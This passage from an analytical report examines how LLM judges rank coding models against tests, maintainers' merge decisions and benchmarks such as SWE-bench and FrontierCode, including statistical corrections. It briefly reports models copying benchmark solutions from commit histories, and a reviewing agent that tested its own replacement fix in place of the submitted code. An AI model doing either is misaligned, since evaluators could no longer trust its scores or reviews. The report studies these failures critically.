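where pA,ₜ and pB,ₜ are each model's chance of solving the task. Tasks that both models always solve or always fail drop out. If A is at least as likely as B to solve every task, A stays ahead unless the judge tends to score wrong patches above correct ones on the tasks that separate the two models.

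In a hypothetical example, models A and B solve the same 50 of 100 tasks, and A alone solves another ten. On those ten tasks, the judge accepts 40% of correct patches and 60% of wrong ones. A's expected score is then two points below B's, no matter how accurate the judge is on the other 90 tasks.

This is the most plausible way for a judge's limits to cause a reversal, but only if the judge does worse than chance on the tasks that matter. Zhou and colleagues found judges doing worse than chance on hard verbal reasoning problems, but these were multiple-choice, where a judge and a weak author can easily pick the same wrong option. The earlier finding from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves also fits this mechanism.

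Programs can fail in more varied ways, so a judge is less likely to make exactly the same mistake as a weak author. But CodeJudgeBench's hard pairs suggest that judges do share some mistakes about code.

The known reversals do not fit this explanation well. Faros compared the 16% and 33% solvers only on failed patches, so judges cannot have produced that result by rejecting correct code. Leniency toward strong authors would have helped the 33% solver. In DevBench, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved almost the same share of tasks but received average scores 1.6 points apart, so a difference in strength cannot explain the gap.

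A judge can reject successful work for reasons other than failing to understand it. In Li's reversal on customer-service conversations, the judge that rejected successful work was GPT-6 Sol, which was far newer than the models it ranked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It often cited a rule that the benchmark's own check ignored.

### How much a stronger judge helps

Reasoning before the verdict has helped judges more than size alone. In CodeJudgeBench, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B averaged 66%, while Self-Taught, a 70-billion-parameter judge that Meta trained specifically for evaluation, averaged 56%. Among the reasoning models, going from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B added only about one point.

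The order of the output also matters. In Mahmud's standard format, the judge gave its verdict first and its reason afterward. Asking GPT-4.1 to trace the code and explain its reasoning before giving a verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false rejects. For the three models that gained most, the instruction to trace the code did not help if the verdict still came first. Taking a majority vote over five answers didn't help either, because the judges gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of modules.

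Training can also improve a small judge. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) trained four models with at most 4 billion parameters on Java functions labeled by tests. Training raised the models' agreement with the tests to between 0.45 and 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 mini scored about the same (0.54) without this training. However, the same five small models wrote the functions used for training and evaluation, so the judges might do worse on code from a stronger model.

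Better models within a family also reject correct code less often. Farrag found that, with the prompt for an explanation and fix, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, and Qwen 3.8 Flash rejected 18.4%.

Across different families, a model's size is a poor guide to how well it reviews code. When Guo and colleagues gave reviewers the organized but unchecked evidence, Qwen3-235B caught 28% of defective patches and Llama 3.1 8B caught 70%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B correctly classified all 122 patches in a held-out set when given the official test results, so the evidence a reviewer receives can matter more than the reviewer's size.

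False accepts are harder to eliminate. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django. All the patches passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The reviewers could read the whole project and run code. They accepted these shares of the wrong patches:

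| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

At high effort, Opus accepted only three fewer wrong patches than Haiku. Raising the effort level made more difference than using a larger model, though Sonnet's improvement was not statistically significant. False rejects were much less common, at 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches across all settings.

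Shen and colleagues' labels are debatable, because for 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the bug report may not require what the stricter test checks. The wrong patches were also unusually hard to judge, since they had all passed the benchmark's tests. Still, even Opus would give generous scores to a model whose failures are mostly wrong patches that pass such tests.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit outside code. GPT-4o was a better judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank as the models being judged got stronger, because both judges missed more of those models' errors. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* also found that judges struggle on harder coding problems.

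A strong judge that can run code does not necessarily test the program it is reviewing. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, run Python while reviewing 143 correct programs and 157 buggy ones. The agent caught every buggy program but rejected 18% of the correct ones, about twice the average for the six judges without tools. Some of those rejections may have been justified, since Farrag had not yet corrected the labels. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it ran commands, the agent first replaced the program with its own fix and then ran only the fix.

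## Fourth explanation: the tests have the order wrong

The explanations so far assume that the test results are correct and the judge is wrong. But tests can reject a patch that works or accept one that doesn't. If those mistakes favor the weaker model enough to put it ahead, a judge that ranks the two models correctly will seem to have reversed them.

The first section's formula covers this case, because a set of tests is itself a yes/no judge. Let q be the share of a model's patches that are really correct, r the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and w the share of wrong patches that they accept. The measured solve rate is then

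p = q·(1 − r) + (1 − q)·w.

If r and w are the same for models A and B, the difference between their solve rates is

pA − pB = (qA − qB)·(1 − r − w).

Suppose model A writes correct patches for 60% of tasks and model B for 50%, and the tests reject 20% of correct patches and accept 20% of wrong ones. The measured solve rates are then 56% and 50%, so A still leads, but by six points instead of ten. Like an AI judge, the tests can reverse the order only by luck, if they are less accurate than chance, or if their errors differ between the models.

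### Tests that reject valid designs

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. An automated filter read the prompts, the tests and various models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the project's code then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

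OpenAI found four main faults:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the code that the prompt never mentions.
- Underspecified prompts leave out a requirement that the tests check and that a model could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the model toward behavior that the tests reject.

Overly strict tests were the most common fault, according to Faros' summary of the audit. They arise because developers usually write tests to check one particular change and don't need to allow for other ways of making it.

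For example, a task might ask for a way to export invoices as a spreadsheet. The original developer named the new function `export_csv`, and the hidden tests call it by that name. A model that builds the same feature but names the function `write_csv` fails, even though its export works.

Models can pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best solve rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% passes 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 are sound, so it must pass at least 105 broken ones. Low-coverage tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passes all of those, it must also pass at least about 36 tasks that have strict tests or a faulty prompt.

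A model can sometimes guess an unstated name from the project's conventions, or it may have seen the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A copied solution would use the names that strict tests require, while a solution the model designed itself might not.

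That difference could reverse a ranking. In an invented example, 30 of 100 tasks have overly strict tests. Model A writes correct patches for 60 tasks, 18 of them with strict tests. Model B writes correct patches for 50, 15 of them with strict tests. But B has seen many of the original fixes, so the strict tests accept 12 of its 15 correct patches and only 3 of A's 18. The measured solve rates are therefore 45% for A and 47% for B. An evaluator would call B stronger and count a judge that preferred A as wrong.

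This example needs a large difference between the models, since B must match the hidden details four times as often as A. OpenAI did not publish how many broken tasks each model passed, so its audit does not show whether differences this large exist.

### What Faros found in 152 disagreements

Faros studied the same problem starting from the judge's scores. It sorted the 152 high-scoring failures mentioned earlier, which came from about 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, by why the judge and the tests disagreed.

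| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Near miss: the right approach, with an incidental error | 47% |
| Valid solution with a different design from the official one | 23% |
| Mechanical breakage, such as a broken import or junk files | 12% |
| Incomplete work or placeholder code | 9% |
| Requested change works, but older tests now fail | 7% |
| Faulty rubric | 1% |

Faros worked out the categories by hand on about a dozen cases, then had a language model do the labeling. For each patch, Faros gave the model the task, the official fix, the test results, the judge's answers to every rubric item, and the official fix's score on the same rubric. If the official fix scored poorly, Faros blamed the rubric and not the tests.

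Faros concludes that about three quarters of these disagreements show the judge working properly, because near misses deserve partial credit. That is a reasonable argument for a graded score, but it doesn't make the tests wrong. Near misses and patches that break existing features still fail to solve the task. Only the 23% of disagreements that involve valid alternative designs are clear cases of tests rejecting correct work.

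Even the 23% is uncertain, because Faros does not say that the labeling model ran any code, and models that only read code often accept wrong patches. The labeling model may have accepted patches for the same reasons the judge favored them. Adapting the tests to the names each patch uses and then running them would be a more reliable check.

Faros also tried using disagreement between the judge and the tests to find broken tasks. This failed because near misses cause disagreements on sound tasks too.

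Faros later reported a figure of about 1% for SWE-bench Verified, but that figure covered only near misses that failed every test for a mechanical reason, so it doesn't contradict the 47%.

The 1% figure also doesn't measure how often tests reject valid designs. If a test file begins by importing `export_csv` and the patch has no function of that name, the file fails to load and every test in it fails, including tests of features that the patch got right. Comparing only patches that pass no tests therefore removes partial successes but can leave in working code with the wrong function name. This is more likely on SWE-bench Pro's feature tasks, which often require new functions, than on bug fixes to functions that already exist.

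The 16% and 33% solvers passed the tests on about 35 and 72 of the 217 tasks. Suppose the tests were too strict but accepted no wrong patches. For the two models to be equally good, the tests would need to have rejected at least 37 more correct patches from the weaker model than from the stronger one.

If OpenAI's estimates apply to these tasks, about 60 to 74 of the 217 are broken. For the order to be wrong, the tests would have to have rejected a correct patch from the weaker model on at least half of those, and none from the stronger model. Faros' count suggests far fewer wrong rejections. Its 23% amounts to about 35 valid designs among 509 patches, or 7%. At that rate, the weaker model would gain about 15 tasks and reach 50, compared with 72 for the stronger model. Some valid designs may have scored too low to be counted, but a gap of about 22 tasks is large.

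Valid designs also have only a small effect on the average score of failed patches. If they score 0.10 higher than other failures, they would have to make up 20% of the weaker model's failures to raise its average by 0.02. That is about 36 patches, enough to make the two models almost equally good. So a model can't raise its average much this way unless it is much better than its solve rate suggests, and Faros' manual review suggested the opposite.

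### Tests that accept wrong patches

The opposite fault is more common on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to the benchmark and reran patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about one in five) failed the new ones.

GPT-5 first used the bug report, the official fix and the existing tests to write new tests for the code that the fix affects. It then wrote subtly wrong versions of the fix that still passed, and added tests to catch them. It also loosened tests that rejected harmless variations.

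One Django task involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

Stronger tests can be too strict. The password test, for instance, is arguably too strict if the bug report never mentions passwords that aren't text. When Yu and colleagues checked their tests by hand, they found that tests for 53 of the 500 tasks enforced details of the official fix. One limited the output to 42 characters only because the official fix did. They corrected these tests before reporting the one-in-five figure. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%.

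The new tests cut the top system's solve rate from 78.8% to 62.2% and moved it from first place to fifth. All 30 systems changed rank. Yu and colleagues conclude from this that the leaderboard may not reflect systems' true ability, but the 30 systems started within 8.4 points of each other. Their paper also contains a second comparison, of 29 models in one simple harness, with a much wider range of ability. The published scores give these results:

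| Group | Original solve rates | Pairs that changed order | Largest original gap in such a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 systems | 70.4% to 78.8% | 69 of 435 | 4.0 points |
| 29 models in one harness | 8.0% to 74.4% | 9 of 406 | 1.8 points |

In the second group, weak tests inflated almost every model's score but hardly changed the order. The new tests rejected 22% of the passing patches from Claude 4.5 Opus, 28% of those from GPT-4o and 30% of those from Llama 4 Scout. The error rates were similar enough across models to keep the order mostly the same, as the formula predicts.

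Among the top 30, the errors varied more. OpenHands with GPT-5 lost 10.6 points, while a version of Warp's coding agent lost 18.4. The largest gap to reverse was the four points between a version of the agent TRAE, which originally solved 75.2% of tasks, and Bloop, which solved 71.2%. With the new tests, Bloop led by 59.6% to 58.0%. A judge that had preferred Bloop would have contradicted the original ranking but matched the one from the better tests.

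So weak tests could explain some apparent reversals between systems with close scores, such as those in Li's pairs of related versions. They are less likely to explain the reversal between Faros' systems, which scored 60% and 66% on the same benchmark, although in Yu and colleagues' data some systems lost up to 7.8 points more than others.

The 17-point gap in Faros' main case is much wider. So is the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mistral Medium 3.5 in DevBench, which is 11 points, or about six without the suspect C# tasks.

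SWE-bench Pro also has weak tests. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, and on 97 of them (64.7%) at least one patch that had passed now failed. That is far more than the 4% to 9% of tasks for which OpenAI named low coverage as the main fault. The two studies used different criteria: Yu and colleagues counted a task if even one patch failed a new test, whereas OpenAI looked for faults serious enough to break a task. Yu and colleagues also sampled only tasks that at least one system had solved.

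### Whether a maintainer would merge the patch

Better tests still measure only whether code works. A project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge (accept) a change, also care whether they can read and maintain the code. We can therefore also check both tests and judges against merge decisions.

In METR's study of merge decisions, maintainers reviewed patches by five models for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks without knowing who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so merge decisions are a noisy standard too. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks scores 50%.

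After this adjustment, the models' merge scores were on average 24.2 points below their test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, which means the tests had missed a fault. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so their rejection doesn't show that the test results were wrong.

METR's method could reveal little about how often tests reject valid patches, because it assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check of this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. That suggests strict tests are less of a problem on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-bench Pro. But METR did not choose the patches at random, and with so few tasks, the true share of tasks with a valid failed patch could be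 as high as about 19%. In an earlier audit, OpenAI also found problems with the design of SWE-bench Verified.

METR's main result is about how high the scores are. The best evidence on the models' order is in METR's appendix, which estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long a task would take a person if the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by merge decisions |
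|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on tests but ties for last on maintainers' merge decisions. METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, which would explain the drop. If the result is real, a judge that ranked GPT-5 below Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be wrong according to the tests but right according to the maintainers.

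But the evidence for that swap is weak. SWE-bench Verified contains few very short or very long tasks, so METR had to extrapolate to estimate the horizons, and it considers only the overall drop reliable. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus were also only one passing patch apart, so the tests barely separated them. The ten-patch gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more meaningful.

Another benchmark turns reviewers' comments into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) takes objections that human reviewers raised to real changes and checks whether a model's patch respects them. Of 644 patches that passed the ordinary tests, 221 failed these additional ones. The order of the four models stayed the same:

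| Model | Passed ordinary tests | Passed both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.2% | 4.3% |

Even the middle two models kept their order, although the gap between them shrank from five points to 3.3. Four models are too few to rule out changes in order in general.

The coding company Cognition has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its tasks and grading rules (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some rules are "blockers", which a patch must satisfy to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches earn a weighted score for correctness, style and similar qualities.

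FrontierCode addresses both faults in ordinary tests. Each task's author checks for weak grading by trying to get a high score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch, and for strict grading by writing a valid solution that differs from the official one and checking that it passes. On complex tasks, a language model can also edit the tests to match a patch's names and wording before they run, which would let the `write_csv` patch in the earlier example pass. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false-accept rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

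The merge standard can still reject code that works. One FrontierCode task asks for a function that prints every warning in a C++ program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocking requirement because a later change to the function could send the first line to a different place from the rest. A maintainer might reasonably insist that every line go through the function. But ordinary tests would not usually check this, and a critic could call the rule too strict.

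Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raises the standard further, with 43% more blockers and more rules on thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a bug that also exists in related code, the model should fix it in both places. This rule rewards the broader fix that a rubric's scope items may penalize.

Cognition scored eight models on both version 1.1 and version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stayed first and second, but Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth. Four of the 28 pairs of models changed order, and the scores in each of those pairs had been no more than three points apart.

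Models swap places by larger margins between FrontierCode and DeepSWE. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is 6.7 points ahead of Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1 and 1.1 points behind it on DeepSWE 1.1. In both comparisons, the tests differ in their tasks as well as their grading rules, so either difference could have caused the swaps.

If patches were judged by whether maintainers would merge them, a judge that prefers cleaner code among working patches could be right. High scores for failed patches are much harder to justify this way, because maintainers rarely want to merge code that doesn't work. For example, the model that solved 16% of tasks got 0.86 from Faros' judge on patches that passed no tests. FrontierCode would give most such patches zero.

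FrontierCode's scores also depend partly on an AI judge, because a language model grades some of the rules on code quality. The maintainers' decisions in METR's study would be a more independent check, but METR did not have an AI judge score the same patches. We therefore can't tell from its results whether AI judges' rankings are closer to the maintainers' or to the tests'.

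## How far apart two models must be for a judge's ranking to hold

A judge that sometimes ranks two models in the wrong order is still useful if it does so only when they are nearly equal. Faros takes this view of its own judge and trusts it to rank models that clearly differ in ability. A more skeptical view is that nobody can tell in advance how large the gap in ability must be for the ranking to hold.

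Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) describe a worst case for a judge's ranking in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If a judge agrees with the tests on 90% of each model's patches, its mistakes on the weaker model could all be false accepts, which would add 10 points to that model's score, while its mistakes on the stronger model could all be false rejects, which would take 10 points away. The judge is therefore guaranteed to rank the models correctly only if their solve rates differ by more than 20 points. For an agreement rate of r, the gap must exceed 2(1 − r), so guaranteeing the order of two models that are two points apart requires agreement above 99%.

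Real mistakes rarely follow this worst-case pattern. In Li's data on SWE-bench Verified, the errors that depended on which model wrote the code mostly favored the stronger model. The gap needed in practice can therefore be smaller than the one that guarantees a correct ranking, but finding it requires measuring the particular judge.

### Faros' resolution limit

Faros treats score differences below about 0.07 (seven points out of 100) as ties because that is the smallest difference it found its judge could reliably detect. It equates that difference with about ten percentage points of solve rate. It does not state how many pairs of models it based the figure on, or how often the judge had to be right for a difference to count as detected.

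The pair with solve rates of 16% and 33% is reversed on failed patches, not in overall scores, so it doesn't break this rule despite the 17-point gap.

The conversion from 0.07 to ten points is less certain. By the first section's formula, if the judge treats both models alike, a ten-point difference in solve rate changes the average score by only a tenth of the gap between the average scores of passing and failed patches. For this judge, that gap was 0.25 on SWE-bench Verified and perhaps 0.10 on SWE-bench Pro, so ten points would change the average score by 0.01 to 0.025. Stronger models' failed patches usually score higher too, which adds to their lead and is a likely reason for the higher figure of 0.07.

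The 33% solver did not get that help. Even if its failures had scored the same as the 16% solver's, its overall lead would have been only 0.017 to 0.043, and the pair would have counted as a tie under the rule. So a ten-point gap in solve rate does not guarantee a score difference that the judge can resolve.

The opposite problem is more serious. A large author offset can produce a large score difference in the wrong direction, as it did in three overall reversals described earlier:

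| Case | True lead of the stronger model | Judge's lead for the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, two judges | 4.8 points | 12.7 and 11.5 points |
| Customer-service agents, GPT-6 Sol as judge | 9.1 points | 17.8 points |
| DevBench, GPT-5.5 and Mistral Medium 3.5 | 11.4 points | 31 points (3.1 out of 10) |

A rule that ignores differences under seven points would have caught none of these. They came from other judges on other tasks, so they don't disprove Faros' limit, but they do show that an evaluator can't apply it to a different judge.

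### Why more tasks do not remove an offset

Random errors partly cancel when an evaluator averages over many tasks, but an author offset pushes every average the same way. Suppose that model A deserves a lead of 0.04 over model B, but the judge gives B an undeserved 0.06. The scores then favor B by 0.02. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the two averages vary independently, adding tasks has this effect:

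| Tasks | Standard error of the difference | Chance that B ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.020 | 84% |
| 800 | 0.010 | 98% |
| 3,200 | 0.005 | over 99.9% |

The extra tasks make the evaluator more certain of the wrong order. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in simulations with judges of unequal quality. As the number of comparisons grew, the 95% confidence intervals from a standard method that treats all judges as equally reliable contained the true scores less often.

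Real judges can also settle on the wrong answer. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. For 23 pairs of systems with a clear winner among users, they measured how many verdicts each judge needed to pick that winner in 95% of random samples. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts per pair for 22 of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna missed the 95% target on 16, even with samples of up to 100 verdicts. The standard here is popularity with users, not working code, so Luna may sometimes have had good reasons to disagree.

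### Choosing among one model's patches

An offset matters less when an evaluator uses the judge to pick the best of several patches that one model wrote for the same task. If three patches deserve 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, and the judge adds 0.06 to each, the first still scores highest. When Faros used its judge this way, it found no effect of style beyond chance.

The offset cancels completely only if the judge adds the same amount to every candidate. Faros also reports that its judge mainly overrates failed work, in which case the offset cancels only partly. If passing patches score 0.90 and failed ones 0.80, adding 0.06 to the failed ones alone cuts the gap from 0.10 to 0.04, and the judge would pick a failed patch more often.

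Faros recommends giving more weight to comparisons within a task, but this protects against offsets only when the same model wrote the candidates. If the judge compares model A's patch with model B's on each of 500 tasks and the evaluator counts the wins, B's offset can help B in every comparison.

### Correcting the scores with a tested sample

An evaluator who can run tests on some of the tasks can measure how much the judge overrates each model and subtract that amount. Faros does this for models with similar scores. On held-out data, the correction recovered most of the ranking accuracy lost because of style. Faros gives no figure, however, and is collecting more test results.

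In an invented example, two models attempt 700 tasks. The evaluator picks 100 at random and runs tests on them. A judge accepts or rejects every patch.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate on the 600 untested tasks | 72% | 75% |
| Judge's acceptance rate on the 100 tested tasks | 70% | 76% |
| Solve rate on the 100 tested tasks | 60% | 52% |
| Amount by which the judge overrates the model | 10 points | 24 points |
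| Corrected solve rate | 62% | 51% |

The judge put B three points ahead on the untested tasks, but the correction puts A 11 points ahead. Part of each overestimate is leniency the judge shows all models. The rest is an offset between the two models, since the judge accepted 35% of A's failed patches (14 of 40) but 58% of B's (28 of 48). Subtracting the whole overestimate removes both.

This method is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable labels. For one model with N untested and n tested tasks, the corrected solve rate has the variance

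Var(judge) / N + Var(judge − test) / n.

The second term is usually larger because n is small. Suppose the judge also rejected four correct patches from each model, so that it disagreed with the tests on 18 of A's 100 tested patches and 32 of B's. The formula gives standard errors of 4.5 points for A and 5.4 for B. If the two estimates vary independently, A's lead is 11 points with a 95% margin of about 14, so B could still be the better model. Because the models attempt the same tasks, pairing their results task by task would usually narrow this margin.

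The judge adds little here. The 100 tested tasks alone would put A eight points ahead, also with a margin of about 14. An improved version of the method, described by Dorner and colleagues, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts track the test results poorly. With the best weights for this example, A's lead is about 9.5 points and the margin falls to 12.

The correction assumes that the judge overrates each model by the same amount on the untested tasks as on the tested ones. Picking the tested tasks at random from the full set makes that true on average. But a company may only be able to test recent work, or parts of its software that already had good tests. If the judge overrated B by 24 points on those tasks but by only 12 on the rest, B's true solve rate on the rest would be 63%, and the correction would have put the wrong model first. Faulty tests can also cause errors, because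 the correction moves each model's score toward its test results.

### One correction for every model

Subtracting the same correction from every model's score doesn't change their ranking, though measuring the judge's errors only once would take less work than measuring them for each model. In the example, the judge overrates the two models by 17 points on average. Subtracting 17 points from both leaves A at 55% and B at 58%, so B is still ahead.

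The standard correction, used by Lee and colleagues, can be less accurate than the raw scores. It solves the first section's formula for p. When both models have the same a and b, this divides the difference between their scores by a − b, which magnifies any offset. Suppose a new version of a model is two points better than the old one, a − b is 0.4, and an offset adds four points to the new version's score. The raw scores show a gain of 0.4 × 2 + 4, or 4.8 points, while the corrected scores show a gain of 4.8 / 0.4, or 12 points.

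Li measured this on pairs of related model versions. Correcting the new version's scores with the judge's error rates from the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Some of the increase comes from sampling noise in the estimated error rates, which the correction formula also magnifies.

Fiedler recommends estimating a − b separately for each model and reporting both the values and their difference. But a shared correction can still rank two models wrongly when their values are similar. On mathematics questions, Gemma 3 12B was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, and the difference in a − b was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With Mistral Large as judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

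Correcting each model's score separately did better in the biology case, where Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The standard formula, applied with each model's own error rates, gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. A version of prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly but put the lead at 14.9 points. So even separate corrections can be far off when the judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

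### How much testing a judge saves

The judge's small contribution in the worked example reflects a general limit. Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit as a multiplier on the number of tested tasks. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the test results for one model, then even with unlimited judging the multiplier is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the example, ρ is about 0.62 for A and 0.40 for B. At best, 100 tests would be worth about 164 tests for A and 119 for B.

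Dorner and colleagues prove that the multiplier cannot exceed two if the judge agrees with the tests no more often than the model succeeds. Judges are therefore least helpful for the newest models. In the over-editing study described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 89.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. To cut the testing by more than half, a judge would have to agree with the tests on more than 89.4% of the model's patches.

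A judge can agree with the tests most of the time and still not reduce the number of tests needed. For a model that solves 90% of tasks, a judge that accepts 90% of patches at random agrees with the tests 82% of the time, and its average score is exactly right. But its verdicts are unrelated to which patches work.

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, yes/no judgments cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave probabilities saved somewhat more labels. The models date from 2024, but the proof does not depend on them. The proof allows larger savings when checking a solution is much easier than producing one, which may be true of some coding tasks.

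Comparing two similar models usually saves even less than measuring one. Two versions of a model tend to solve the same tasks, so the difference between them depends on a few tasks where they diverge. Under simplifying assumptions, Li shows that

gain for a comparison = gain for one model × (1 − r) / (1 − e),

where the gain is the multiplier minus one, r is the correlation between the two versions' test results, and e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. With r = 0.6 and e = 0.2, a judge that makes 100 tests worth 150 for one model makes them worth only 125 for the comparison. In Li's data, adding the judge to 80 tested tasks narrowed the confidence interval by just 5%, which is about what nine more tests would have done.

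### Ranking a new model without testing it

Several recent methods try to correct a judge without any reliable labels for the new model. One is ANCHOR, introduced in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It uses older models that people have also compared to estimate how strongly the judge responds to real differences in quality and how much it favors features such as length and formatting. It then applies both estimates to the new model. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, ANCHOR estimated scores more accurately than competing methods.

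ANCHOR assumes that the measured features capture the judge's bias. That assumption is hard to meet for Faros' style effect, because Faros could not trace the effect to comments, logging or any other feature it could count.

A judge's comparisons alone cannot reveal its bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for a common model in which an answer's apparent quality is its true quality plus a bonus for some feature, such as elaborate wording. Suppose elaborate answers appear two points better than plain ones. They may really be two points better, or they may be equally good and get a two-point bonus. Both cases predict the same verdicts, however many comparisons the judge makes. In results from real judges, 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about which case was true.

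Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to use a few trusted labels, at least ten in their experiments, to check whether a correction improves the ranking before using it. The second is to show the judge the same content written in two ways, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the presentation. For code, the second remedy would be the rewriting test suggested earlier for Faros' style effect.

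### Using several judges

Another common proposal is to average the scores of several judges. Maple (2026), in *Your benchmarks are lying to you, and your judge is to blame!*, recommends this after having three judges grade the same work by six coding models. All three ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, but their rankings differed below it. One judge ranked GPT-5.3 third, and the other two ranked it fifth. Maple had no test results to show which order was right.

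Averaging the judges' scores helps if their offsets differ. If three judges overrate a model by 0.08, 0.00 and −0.02, their average overrates it by only 0.02. But if the offsets are 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, the average offset is 0.06, and adding more judges of the same kind won't reduce it.

On code, judges share at least some of these errors. All three of Li's judges were more lenient toward failed patches from the stronger submissions, so averaging their judgments would leave most of that tendency. On customer-service conversations, however, a majority vote of the four judges would have ranked the agents correctly and avoided the reversal.

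Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap when they decide whether one sentence follows from another. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ).

Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. On one dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, less often than its best member (84.2%). More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt.

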